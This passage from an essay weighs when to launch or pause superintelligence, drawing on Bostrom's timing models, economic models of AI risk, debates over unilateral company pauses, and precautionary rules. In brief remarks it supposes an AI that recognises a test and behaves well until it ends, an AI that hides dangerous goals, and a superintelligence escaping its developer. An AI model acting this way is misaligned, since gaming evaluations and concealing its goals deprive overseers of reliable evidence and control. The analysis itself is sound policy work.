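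Much smaller budgets are easier to defend, since the first projects usually achieve the most per dollar. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, equivalent to about 15 cents per American. That figure is old, but spending could grow enormously from there without approaching 1% of GDP.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with logarithmic utility, 30% annual growth and a 3% discount rate, people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The growth rate makes this sacrifice less absurd than it sounds, because it would bring them back to today's standard of living in about seven years. But the figure applies to removing the danger completely, which nobody is offering, so it doesn't show that spending that much on research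 would be sensible.

### What LeCun actually said

Growiec and Prettner go further and claim that people should give up at least 10% of consumption every year even if p(doom) is as low as LeCun, a prominent sceptic, puts it. If that were right, someone could accept his very low estimate and still support a huge safety budget.

The paper gives LeCun's estimate once as 0% and once as below 0.01%. The second figure comes from *List of p(doom) values* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, which explains it only as "less likely than an asteroid". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) reported LeCun's view that any guess is a wild one, but that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Neither comparison is a percentage. Someone who puts the chance of nuclear holocaust at 5% could agree with the nuclear comparison and still think AI has a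 0.5% chance of ending humanity.

The spending calculation uses a risk of about 2%, not 0.01%. It combines a 1% chance that the AI is dangerous from the start with a further 1% chance that it turns deadly after 50 years. Growiec and Prettner chose those numbers to illustrate LeCun's position, and they warn readers not to attribute them to him. Their illustration multiplies the 2% by a 50% chance that such an AI arrives and a 1% chance that it then takes over, which gives 0.01%. The spending calculation leaves out those two steps, so the risk it uses is 200 times larger.

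For a risk of 0.01%, the same formula gives about 0.2% of consumption a year instead of at least 10%. For an average American, that would be a little over $100 in the first year.

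## Estimate how much risk a delay removes

Growiec and Prettner calculated what people should pay to eliminate the danger from AI. A delay removes only part of that danger, so even someone with a p(doom) of 50% for a launch today needs to know how quickly safety work would lower that figure before deciding how long to wait.

### When to stop waiting

Suppose a safe superintelligence would save everyone alive on the day it launches. In each year before the launch, a share m of people die. A year of safety work removes a share r of the remaining risk, so r is the rate of safety progress. If the remaining risk is p, one more year of waiting lowers it by r × p. The wait costs the lives of those who die during it, but only if the launch would have succeeded, because a failed launch would have killed the same people anyway. The expected loss is therefore m × (1 − p). The gain and the loss are equal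 when

**p = m ÷ (m + r).**

People should wait while the risk is above this level and launch once it falls that far.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom sets m at 2.5% a year. If r is 10%, the launch point is 2.5 ÷ 12.5, or 20%, and a risk that starts at 50% takes about nine years to get there. The last two columns of the table replace the death rate with a 0.1% yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. (The rates compound continuously, so 10% removes slightly less than a tenth of the risk in a year, and 50% removes 39%.)

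| Rate of safety progress | Launch point, m = 2.5% | Wait from a 50% risk | Launch point, m = 0.1% | Wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 71% | none | 9% | 170 years |
| 10% a year | 20% | 9 years | 1% | 39 years |
| 50% a year | 5% | under 5 years | 0.2% | 11 years |

With a starting risk of 50% and the 2.5% annual death rate, people shouldn't wait at all if progress is 1% a year. A year of work would lower the risk by half a percentage point, while the expected loss from waiting would be 1.25% of everyone alive. If progress is 50% a year, they should wait, but the work is soon done. The longest wait is a little over nine years, when progress is about 8% a year.

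The 0.1% column is closer to the impersonal view. If the main concern is humanity's long future, the important loss from waiting is the chance that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic ends that future before a safe superintelligence could prevent it. Two people who agree on everything about AI, including progress of 10% a year, could disagree by 30 years about when to launch it. If both start from the AI researchers' median of 5%, one will want to launch immediately and the other to wait 16 years.

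The simple rule leaves out a great deal, including the value of the years people live while they wait. Bostrom's formula counts those years, which makes the launch point (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch. At 10% progress, counting them adds only about three months to the wait. It matters more when safety work achieves nothing (r = 0). Under the simple rule, launching is then better however dangerous the AI is, while Bostrom's formula gives a break-even risk of 97%, the same as in the choice between launching now and never.

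The 2.5% death rate is also too high for a short wait. At the actual rate of about 0.75% a year, the nine-year wait becomes 20 years. The right answer for people now alive is between nine and 20 years, because their death rate will rise as they age.

Bostrom then adds discounting and quality of life. By his formulas, a discount rate of 3% a year lengthens the wait at 10% progress to between 11 and 12 years, because the distant centuries people are waiting for count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to under seven years. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, people should still wait more than three years, until the risk had fallen to about 35%, because a very large prize also gives them reason to protect their chance of getting it.

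### Study the finished system

The rule assumes that safety work removes the same share of the risk every year. Bostrom thinks the rate will change, because researchers can study only weaker systems until somebody builds the one that matters. His fuller model splits the wait into two phases. Before anybody can build the system, safety work makes moderate progress. Once the system exists, its developers hold it back, and they can probe it, try out controls on it and use its abilities to speed up the safety research. Progress is then very fast for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, moderate for several years, and very slow after that.

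An invented example shows how this affects the launch date. A finished system has a 40% chance of killing everyone. Three months of study halve that to 20%, and a further year brings it down to 12%. Progress then slows to 5% a year. If m is 2.5%, the launch point at that rate is a 33% risk. The system is already below that, so the developers should launch after 15 months, because further work is too slow to justify the deaths during the wait. If m is 0.1%, they should work for another 36 years.

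In most of Bostrom's scenarios, it is best to pause for months or a few years once the system exists. In several, it is also best to hurry through the first phase, because a month of study removes more risk after the system exists than before. His slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" sums up this reasoning. The reasoning depends on a burst of safety progress that Bostrom assumes and hasn't measured, and on developers being willing to stop when they have just won a race.

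Some historical evidence supports the idea that safety researchers need advanced systems to study. According to the 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, research on making AI pursue the right goals went badly before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, because researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and worked on theory and toy problems instead. The essay concludes that safety research may not flourish while other AI research is on hold. But a pause in 2026 would leave researchers with far better systems than they had in 2019. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that people could keep running existing models during a pause on training new ones. Researchers could go on studying those models, and patients and businesses could go on using them, so a delay would also do less harm.

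Safety work can also reveal how dangerous a system is. In another of Bostrom's models, a finished system's chance of causing a catastrophe could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and its developers consider all seven equally likely. They test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails equals its risk at that moment. By the first test, the average risk is 40%. The developers should lower this estimate to 24% if the system passes and raise it to 64% if it fails.

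With such tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. Unless the system starts out very dangerous, the expected wait is usually no more than a year or two. But these crude tests can only expose a terrible system, not reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The model also leaves out the possibility that an AI recognises a test and behaves well until it is over, which would make a pass much weaker evidence. Bostrom stresses that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

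### Add a pause to Jones's model

*The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model of an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone in any year it runs. Houlden assumes the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, which makes AI less attractive. In one case, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

Houlden then tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, for an AI that brings growth of 30% a year. In most cases the pause reduces the value of the future by around 0.4%. It helps only if risk aversion is low and either the risk falls to 0.9% or the planner discounts the future very little. In the best case it increases the value of the future by 3.27%.

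Low risk aversion favours the pause because people with low risk aversion run the AI for longer. In Jones's original example, people with logarithmic utility run it for 40 years, so cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.9% lowers the total risk from 33% to 30%. More risk-averse people, with a gamma of 2, switch it off after four and a half years, so the same cut lowers their total risk by less than half a percentage point.

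Houlden also looked for the best length of pause if the yearly risk falls by 10% or 20% for each year of pausing. In the published table, a pause is worthwhile in only a few cases. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction, because the code had picked the best choice among nearby ones and missed better choices further away. With the new code, pausing is worthwhile in more cases, but the old table is still in the post, so anyone who cites it against pausing is relying on a known error. Houlden also says that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people invest in safety research.

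### If rivals keep going

All these models assume a single decision-maker who controls the launch. But if one company stops, others may carry on, and the delay that counts is the delay to the first dangerous system anywhere. If a company with a six-month lead stops for a year, it delays that system by at most six months, and a rival that may be less careful then takes the lead.

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) uses this to attack a position he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Its supporters, he says, think that any company that takes the danger seriously must stop now and any employee who does must quit, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". His own first choice, Plan A, is a worldwide pause, ideally lasting decades. If that proves impossible, he wants the leading safety-minded companies to follow Plan C, in which they stop together for as long as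 their joint lead lasts, use the time for safety research with systems on the brink of superintelligence, and launch just before the less careful companies overtake them. Companies that had stopped years earlier would no longer have the lead this plan requires.

Plan C is close to Bostrom's advice, since both save the pause for when a month of safety work should achieve the most. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leader to use its lead to pause, because this requires no new government powers and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says current leads are a few months at most. If the risk starts at 50% and safety progress is 50% a year, using a six-month lead lowers the risk to 39%, and using a two-month lead lowers it only to 46%. Unless safety progress is much faster than that during the pause, the launch under Plan C will still be very dangerous.

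Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, also opposes stopping alone. He argues that companies need a lead and some market power to afford expensive safety measures, so if the leaders paused now, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize, the company Barnett co-founded, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.)

This objection weakens another common argument against pausing, that people would die waiting for cures. If a rival would launch a safe superintelligence during the pause, the cures would arrive almost on time and the pause would cause few deaths. A critic can't attribute a full year of deaths to a pause while insisting it wouldn't delay anything.

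Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Plan C amounts to the same thing as the plan of people who simply want to win. Both rest on the argument that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. Buterin has a point, because every company can make this argument, and a company racing to gain a lead gives its rivals a reason to speed up. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's reply that he has always preferred a pause that includes governments, with a pause among the safety-minded companies as his second choice. Alexander accepts that those companies might fail to agree on one.

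In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the hopeful outcomes depend on doing Plan C well. But he doubts that calls for a stop would damage Plan C. He expects reasonable ones to help it on balance, though he isn't sure.

Objections about rivals are weaker against a pause that the rivals also join. In the Astral Codex Ten dialogue, the supporter keeps proposing a pause with China, and the opponent keeps answering that China would race ahead. The supporter grants that China might refuse to sign, or might sign and cheat. These possibilities are good reasons to ask how a treaty would work, but they don't show that a mutual pause would fail.

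### Pause and see who follows

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments aimed at more capable AI. It moves the staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than first agreeing on a definition with everyone else, and offers to adapt the terms later. If others don't follow, the company resumes training.

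A company that tries this and fails loses only part of its lead. If it is six months ahead and waits two months for the others, it still has a four-month lead if nobody follows. Suppose losing those two months raises the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, while a general pause would lower it by ten. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance that the others follow is better than one in eleven, leaving aside the lives lost to the delay itself.

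Irving also thinks Alexander oversimplifies the game theory. A company that promises to pause if its rivals do has to act on ambiguous evidence about them, and companies seldom act on such evidence. This is a drawback of the conditional promise, even though it may be easier to get than an agreement to stop first. Irving's plan has a similar difficulty later, because the company has to judge whether the others have really followed before it decides whether to resume.

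Lifland proposes something similar for countries. He wants the United States to pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing.

### How a pause can add risk

A pause on companies training models won't necessarily stop anyone from making faster chips or inventing better methods. When it ends, developers could use several years of these improvements at once. One large jump in capability is probably more dangerous than several small ones, because people get no chance to find faults in intermediate systems and adapt to them. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire.

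Governments could limit computing power as well. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) sees this as the best source of leverage, because advanced AI needs huge numbers of chips from a specific supply chain. But research on better methods is much harder to monitor, and each improvement makes the chips that escape control more useful. For example, if a secret project has an eighth of the computing power it needs, and better methods halve the requirement every year, it will have enough after three years. A treaty that controls only chips might therefore delay such a project by years but not decades.

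Tighter enforcement could extend the pause, but it has dangers of its own. *AI pause will likely backfire* warns that enforcing a global pause risks tyranny, and Carlsmith's main worries include the concentration of power and the loss of ground to authoritarian governments. A permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe too, so its probability belongs in the same calculation. If a ban removed ten percentage points of risk from AI and created a three-point risk of permanent tyranny, it would lower the total by only seven. An exemption for national security would avoid some of the intrusion, but Bostrom points out that it could push AI work into the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight. (Some critics also fear that a pause would never end, a risk that Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks is low.)

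If a pause comes too early and achieves nothing, people may also refuse to pause again when it would help. If campaigners call for a pause, are ignored and no disaster follows, people may take their later warnings less seriously. Bostrom's list of possible failures is a reason to design a pause carefully, but he gives no probabilities for them, so the list doesn't show that a pause would raise the risk overall.

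Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports trying hard to restrain AI despite these dangers. He thinks opponents often avoid the basic problem that each new level of AI might need more safety work than a race leaves time for. If they accept that this could happen and still reject all restraint, he says, their plan for that situation is to die. He especially favours "building the brakes", so that governments could slow AI down if the evidence got worse. Governments can build them without deciding now how long a pause should be.

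Herman Cappelen, one of the philosophers behind the survival stories, and other co-authors have argued that safety work can make things worse. They assume that AI will eventually fail whatever anyone does, that a more powerful AI does more damage when it fails, and that safety measures postpone the failure until AI is more powerful. By analogy, a climber who is certain to fall is better off without equipment that lets her climb higher first. The argument depends mostly on the first assumption. If safety work gives a decent chance that AI never fails catastrophically, it can be worthwhile even if the remaining failures are worse. The argument is also weaker against delay than against other safety measures, because a delay limits AI's power while safety research continues.

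Safety work could also lead someone to launch too soon. Suppose a government believes an enemy has a 5% chance of destroying it each year. If safety work cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year, the government would serve its own interests best by launching once that risk falls to 33%, while the earlier table puts the best launch point for humanity as a whole at 1%. The government would wait at a risk of 40%, but a new technique that cut the risk to 30% would lead it to launch. An agreement that makes such a government feel safer could therefore reduce the risk from AI even if it never mentions AI.

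### Six weeks of pause, three days of delay

A pause in training can delay dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the pause. In November 2026, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimated delay is short because Anthropic postponed one training run and didn't stop its other research.

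A different rule would achieve more with a shorter wait. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day period in which it won't use a new model to develop the next one. Lifland estimates that continuing this throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects that if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improved model, it would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These rules slow the use of each model to build its successor, and the delays accumulate from one model to the next.

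Relatively few people would die during a delay of two or three days, but the delay would also remove little risk. Suppose the risk is 5%, safety work reduces it by 10% of its current level each year, and a safe superintelligence would prevent every death. A delay of two and a half days then saves about 280,000 expected lives and loses about 400,000. If the risk is 20%, it saves about 1.1 million and loses 340,000. A delay ten times longer would multiply both figures by about ten, so whether such a short delay is worthwhile depends far more on the risk and the rate of progress than on its length.

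The estimate of two to three days measures only how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. If Anthropic moved researchers from training to safety for the six weeks, as Irving's version of a pause requires, it could reduce the risk much more than two or three days of ordinary safety work would.

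## Ask which mistakes can be undone

Anthropic can end its six-week delay whenever it likes. If the delay proves needless, the company will have lost some time, but nobody could undo a launch that killed everyone. Many people therefore favor caution when in doubt, even when the two mistakes appear equally bad.

### The asymmetry argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who delay superintelligence needlessly can end the delay and still get most of the benefits.
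2. If superintelligence kills everyone, nobody is left to correct the mistake.
3. During a delay, people can learn things that would change their decision.
4. Therefore, when launching and waiting have equal expected losses, people should wait.

Some of those who say the benefits of AI will still be available later are keen to have them. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* together, write that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They argue that humanity doesn't have to choose between gambling on the benefits now and never having them, because it can take the time to do the job properly.

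Calling extinction "irreversible" can mean that it is a bigger loss, because it takes away all the years that would have followed, or that it ends people's chance to learn and choose again. The expected-value comparison already includes the size of the loss, as L. If someone counts eight billion lives, or every later generation, and then adds a penalty because the loss is permanent, they have counted the same thing twice.

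A comparison of expected losses may leave out the chance to learn. Suppose two AI systems could each do 500 units of damage. One would do it all in a day. The other would do 50 a year for ten years, and its owners could switch it off after the first year. If we assume that nobody steps in, the expected loss is 500 for both. If the owners would switch off the slow system, its expected loss is only 50. Once the calculation includes what people would do with later information, someone who goes by expected value has no further reason to treat equal expected losses differently because one mistake can be undone.

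### What it is worth to find out first

In disputes about nature, economists worked out the value of learning before acting. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered choices such as whether to log an ancient redwood forest, which people can put off until next year but can't undo once they have felled the trees. They showed that when people will later learn more about what the forest is worth, the expected benefits of logging must exceed the expected costs by enough to make up for losing the option to preserve it, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. The same year, Claude Henry similarly showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose irreversible projects too often.

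In a hypothetical example, a company has finished a powerful AI that has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being dangerous. Launching it gains 100 if it is safe and loses 500 if it is dangerous. Waiting a year reduces the gain to 90.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 | 40 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then launch | 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500 | 31 |
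| Wait for a perfect test, launch only if the system passes | 0.9 × 90 | 81 |
| Never launch | 0 | 0 |

A perfect test raises the value of waiting by 50, because the company never launches a dangerous system. This gain is the option value, and it far exceeds the 9 lost by waiting. If the company learns nothing during the year, it faces the same risk for a smaller benefit and should have launched at once.

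Real tests fall somewhere in between. A test that never flags a safe system as dangerous is worth waiting for if it catches at least 18% of dangerous ones. A test that catches half of the dangerous systems is worth waiting for if it wrongly flags fewer than about one safe system in five. So even a mediocre test can justify a delay, if the company acts on the result.

The example also depends on the damage being permanent. If the owners of a dangerous system could always shut it down after 50 units of damage, launching immediately would be worth 85, which beats even the perfect test.

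### Learning before use and learning by use

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should switch to a technology that improves faster than the old one but might be harmful. In their numerical example, the new technology has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to appear. When it appears, half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and the damage in each is one to five times what the technology produces there.

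Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the estimated risk. By their formula, the 20% chance falls to about 8% after 20 such years and to about 3% after 40. The best plan is therefore to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, then in the others as confidence grows. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

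Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should take longer to spread. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and when a technology improves quickly, most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little of the total. But their model works only if growth stays below the discount rate, which they set at 4% a year, so we can't extend the result to the 10% or 30% annual growth that Jones and others consider.

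The long waits are also partly due to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that the new technology is no better than the old one at first. Their formulas then imply that no sector should adopt it for about 18 years in the slower case and nine in the faster one. If the new technology in the slower case started out 50% better than the old one, about 12% of sectors should adopt it immediately and the rest within 29 years, which is still cautious.

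In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Gans (2024) objects to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that time reveals the danger even if nobody uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms show up only when people use AI in the real world. For example, laboratory tests might show that a chatbot gives wrong answers, but not what happens to schools when every pupil has one.

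Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but, if it is harmful, also does 5 units of damage in each. A government that can't learn anything should use it only if the chance of harm is below 20%. Now suppose that the chance is 30%, and that using AI everywhere in the first period reveals for certain whether it is harmful. The first period loses 0.5 on average. But there is a 70% chance that the government can then enjoy the benefit safely, so the trial gains 0.2 overall. A trial is worthwhile at any chance of harm up to one in three. (The January 2024 version prints the general formula for this limit with a sign error. The working in the proof gives (1 + δ)b ÷ (d + δb), where b is the benefit, d the damage and δ the weight on the second period.)

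That calculation assumes that the government can withdraw a harmful AI. Gans compares four cases with a world in which nobody learns anything.

| How people learn | If they can withdraw AI | If they can't withdraw AI |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, some pessimists faster |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, no change for pessimists |

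An optimist here is someone who expects, from what they already know, that AI will do more good than harm. In the example, when nobody can withdraw AI, an optimist who sees a 15% chance of harm should start with about 70% of its possible uses instead of all. A pessimist who sees a 21% chance should start with slightly under half instead of none.

Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, from which a society can recover and learn. After extinction, nobody would be left to apply what was learned from using the system. People can still learn about a dangerous system by using weaker ones, which is a good reason not to keep all AI in the laboratory. But that possibility doesn't justify releasing a system that might kill everyone in order to learn whether it is safe.

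Acemoglu and Lensman's gradual approach is also hard to apply to extinction. In their model, a disaster harms only the sectors that have adopted the technology. A superintelligence that escaped from one company could kill people who had never used it, so keeping it out of the rest of the economy wouldn't protect them. The case for waiting would then apply to the first launch, because slowing adoption afterwards would be too late.

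For less extreme dangers, the two papers are closer than their conclusions suggest. Acemoglu and Lensman allow that early use might help people learn, and suggest studying experiments in a few sectors. Gans wants governments to make harmful AI easier to withdraw or replace. One of his proposals is to fund several designs, so that regulators have an alternative if the dominant one proves harmful. He cites nuclear power, where early choices that served military needs locked the industry into designs it might not have chosen on other criteria.

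### Evidence that comes too late

A test helps only if the result arrives while people can still act on it. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving's (2026) essay for Time, argues that the answers probably won't arrive in time. Irving has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. The 50% is a rough figure that reflects several basic disagreements about AI that he doesn't expect anyone to settle until it is too late to change course.

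This seems to undermine the asymmetry argument, since there is no point in waiting for an answer that comes too late. But at Irving's odds, the company in the invented example shouldn't launch even if it had nothing to learn by waiting, because launching a system with a 50% chance of being dangerous would be worth −200. A pause on those grounds would have to lower the risk through safety work, since it wouldn't settle the debate.

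Irving has a stronger point against people who want more evidence before they restrict AI at all. In their case, "wait and see" means letting development continue, even though it sounds cautious. The International AI Safety Report 2026, to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes the problem, as summarised in One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*: governments may act on poor evidence if they act early, or act too late if they wait for good evidence. Option value favours waiting only when waiting keeps the choice open, and a government that holds off on rules while companies approach superintelligence may be giving up its options.

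The same problem affects a promise to stop later. Lifland quotes Amodei calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but saying that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That promise is valuable if the evidence comes before the dangerous system exists. If Irving is right about the timing, the promise may never take effect.

### Can people really end a delay?

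The people who die during a delay are the clearest exception to the claim that delay is recoverable. On the impersonal view, humanity's recovery matters most. But on the person-affecting view, both mistakes do irreversible harm because both kill people, and they differ in how many die and whether the survivors can still learn and choose again.

Option value can also count against precaution, as the economist Charles Kolstad argued about climate policy in 1996. Carbon dioxide is hard to remove from the air, but it is also hard to recover money spent on equipment for cutting emissions. If people might soon learn that a danger was exaggerated, they have a reason to delay precautions they couldn't reverse.

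A permanent pause would be the least reversible precaution. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies of it, because humanity would never reach its technological potential. By that definition, a permanent ban on superintelligence could be an existential catastrophe. If such a ban lost half the value of humanity's future, a pause that cut the risk of extinction by five percentage points would be worthwhile only if it had less than about a 10% chance of becoming permanent.

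wolajacy expects a pause to become permanent because investors would leave. On this account, two forces drive AI forward: Moore's law, meaning the long-run improvement of computer chips, and a huge increase in investment. Investment depends on momentum, and markets take fright easily, so it would be hard to restart once a pause had stopped it. Only Moore's law would be left.

That would be slow, but it would be a long way from permanent stagnation. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, chips make up for a tenfold fall in spending in under seven years and a hundredfold fall in about 13. (Chips might improve more slowly if AI companies stopped buying them.) A delay of that length would still be terrible for people who are already old.

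Grace finds it hard to understand the fear of an endless halt. She compares it to someone on fire refusing to have the flames put out in case they never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as good as its supporters think, people are unlikely to forget about it. She also thinks those who fear an endless halt assume that people today are far more capable than their successors of getting AI built.

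Her argument is more reassuring for humanity than for the people now alive. Suppose governments have a 10% chance of lifting a ban in each decade. The ban then has a 66% chance of lasting 40 years, which would make it permanent for many of today's adults, but only a 0.5% chance of lasting 500 years. That is a small risk on the impersonal view, but on the person-affecting view, even a ban that governments are almost certain to lift eventually could deprive most people of everything they hoped to gain.

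Both outcomes have happened before. Biologists stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them within about two years, under new safety rules. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban was still in force 50 years later. AI companies would have far more money to gain from ending a pause than aircraft makers did from ending that ban, which supports Grace. But two cases are far too few to estimate a probability from.

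The design of a pause also matters. In their plans, Irving and Lifland specify in advance what would end the pause if others didn't join it, but a successful pause could still last a long time. An expiry date would help, because supporters would need fresh agreement to extend the pause.

### When rare disasters dominate the calculation

Climate economists have already argued about what to do when a calculation depends mostly on disasters that nobody has observed. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman of Harvard presented what he called the dismal theorem. We have so little evidence about extreme warming that we can't rule out disasters far worse than the central forecast, and their probabilities may fall only slowly as the disasters get worse, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. If the harm also grows without limit as people's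 consumption approaches zero, the expected loss is infinite, so no precaution is too expensive.

A list of disasters shows why a fat tail matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing 1, a 2% chance of losing 10 and a 0.4% chance of losing 100, with each further disaster ten times as bad as the last and a fifth as likely. The first three add 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 to the expected loss, and each later disaster adds twice as much as the one before, so the total depends almost entirely on where the list stops. If each disaster were instead a twentieth as likely as the last, each would add half as much as the one before, and the total would never exceed 0.2.

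William Nordhaus of Yale replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman had made an important point but that the theorem holds only under special conditions. People would have to regard near-zero consumption as infinitely bad and so give up almost everything to avoid even the tiniest chance of it, which nobody does. With a limit on how bad things can get, the expected loss is finite and one can again compare costs and benefits in the ordinary way. Nordhaus also expected governments to learn as the climate changed and to correct their policies. Weitzman agreed in later work that the infinity shouldn't be taken literally, but maintained that the answer still depends heavily on where one puts the limit.

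On the person-affecting view, extinction sets the limit on losses, because AI can't kill more than the eight billion people who exist. Many AI researchers put the risk at 5% or more, which is too high to count as a remote possibility, so they can defend a precaution without the dismal theorem.

The impersonal view is more exposed to Weitzman's problem because it makes the loss so large that a change in risk far too small to estimate can determine the conclusion. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, since even that loss is finite, but the conclusion is just as sensitive to guesses about extreme outcomes.

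Nordhaus's hope that people will correct course is less comforting for AI than for the climate. Scientists can measure warming as it happens, over decades, but an AI with dangerous goals might hide them, and the time between the first clear sign and a catastrophe could be very short.

### Rules for probabilities nobody trusts

If the calculation depends on numbers nobody trusts, one response is to use a rule that needs fewer of them. The best-known rule comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment. It states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason for postponing" cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation.

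This is a modest rule. It removes one excuse, uncertainty, but a government can still refuse a precaution because it costs too much or wouldn't work. If governments applied the same wording to AI, it would rule out the reply that nobody has proved the danger. It wouldn't answer Bostrom or Barnett, who accept the danger and argue about what delay would lose. (Stronger versions of the precautionary principle make developers prove that their technology is safe, which is a rule about the burden of proof.)

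Another approach is to set a ceiling on the probability of disaster. Ronak_Mehta (2025), in *Ronak_Mehta's Shortform*, a collection of forum posts, recalls two ceilings from physics. Arthur Compton, a leader of the project that built the first atomic bomb, reportedly wanted the work to go ahead only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below about three in a million. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, later said there had been no such threshold, because ignition was impossible. Decades later, some people feared that a particle collider in New York might set off a reaction that destroyed the Earth. Physicists reassured them that the probability was below two in a hundred million.

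The physicist Adrian Kent objected that a risk of two in a hundred million was not reassuring, because multiplied by the world's population at the time, it came to 120 expected deaths. He calculated that matching the standards for ordinary radiation hazards would require a risk of about one in a million billion per year.

Almost nobody thinks the risk from superintelligence would be below these ceilings. Even the median sceptic in the 2023 collaboration put the risk of extinction or lasting collapse at 0.12%, which is 400 times Compton's reported limit. But a sensible ceiling also depends on what people get in return. The collider offered knowledge of physics, whereas AI might offer much longer lives. Aaronson's 2% and the break-even risks in Jones's model are much higher ceilings because they take the benefits into account.

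Under maximin, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities. In the invented example, launching could lose 500 and never launching loses nothing, so the company should never launch. That would still be the answer if the chance of a dangerous system were one in a trillion, which is a good reason not to use maximin for everything.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner adapts John Rawls's conditions for using maximin. The rule applies when people lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what they can secure anyway, and face an outcome they couldn't accept. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic. The conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes fit AI well, but people differ in how much they care about the gains. A healthy 25-year-old might be content with an ordinary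 long life, while someone with a fatal disease can't count on one and may care about little except the chance of a cure.

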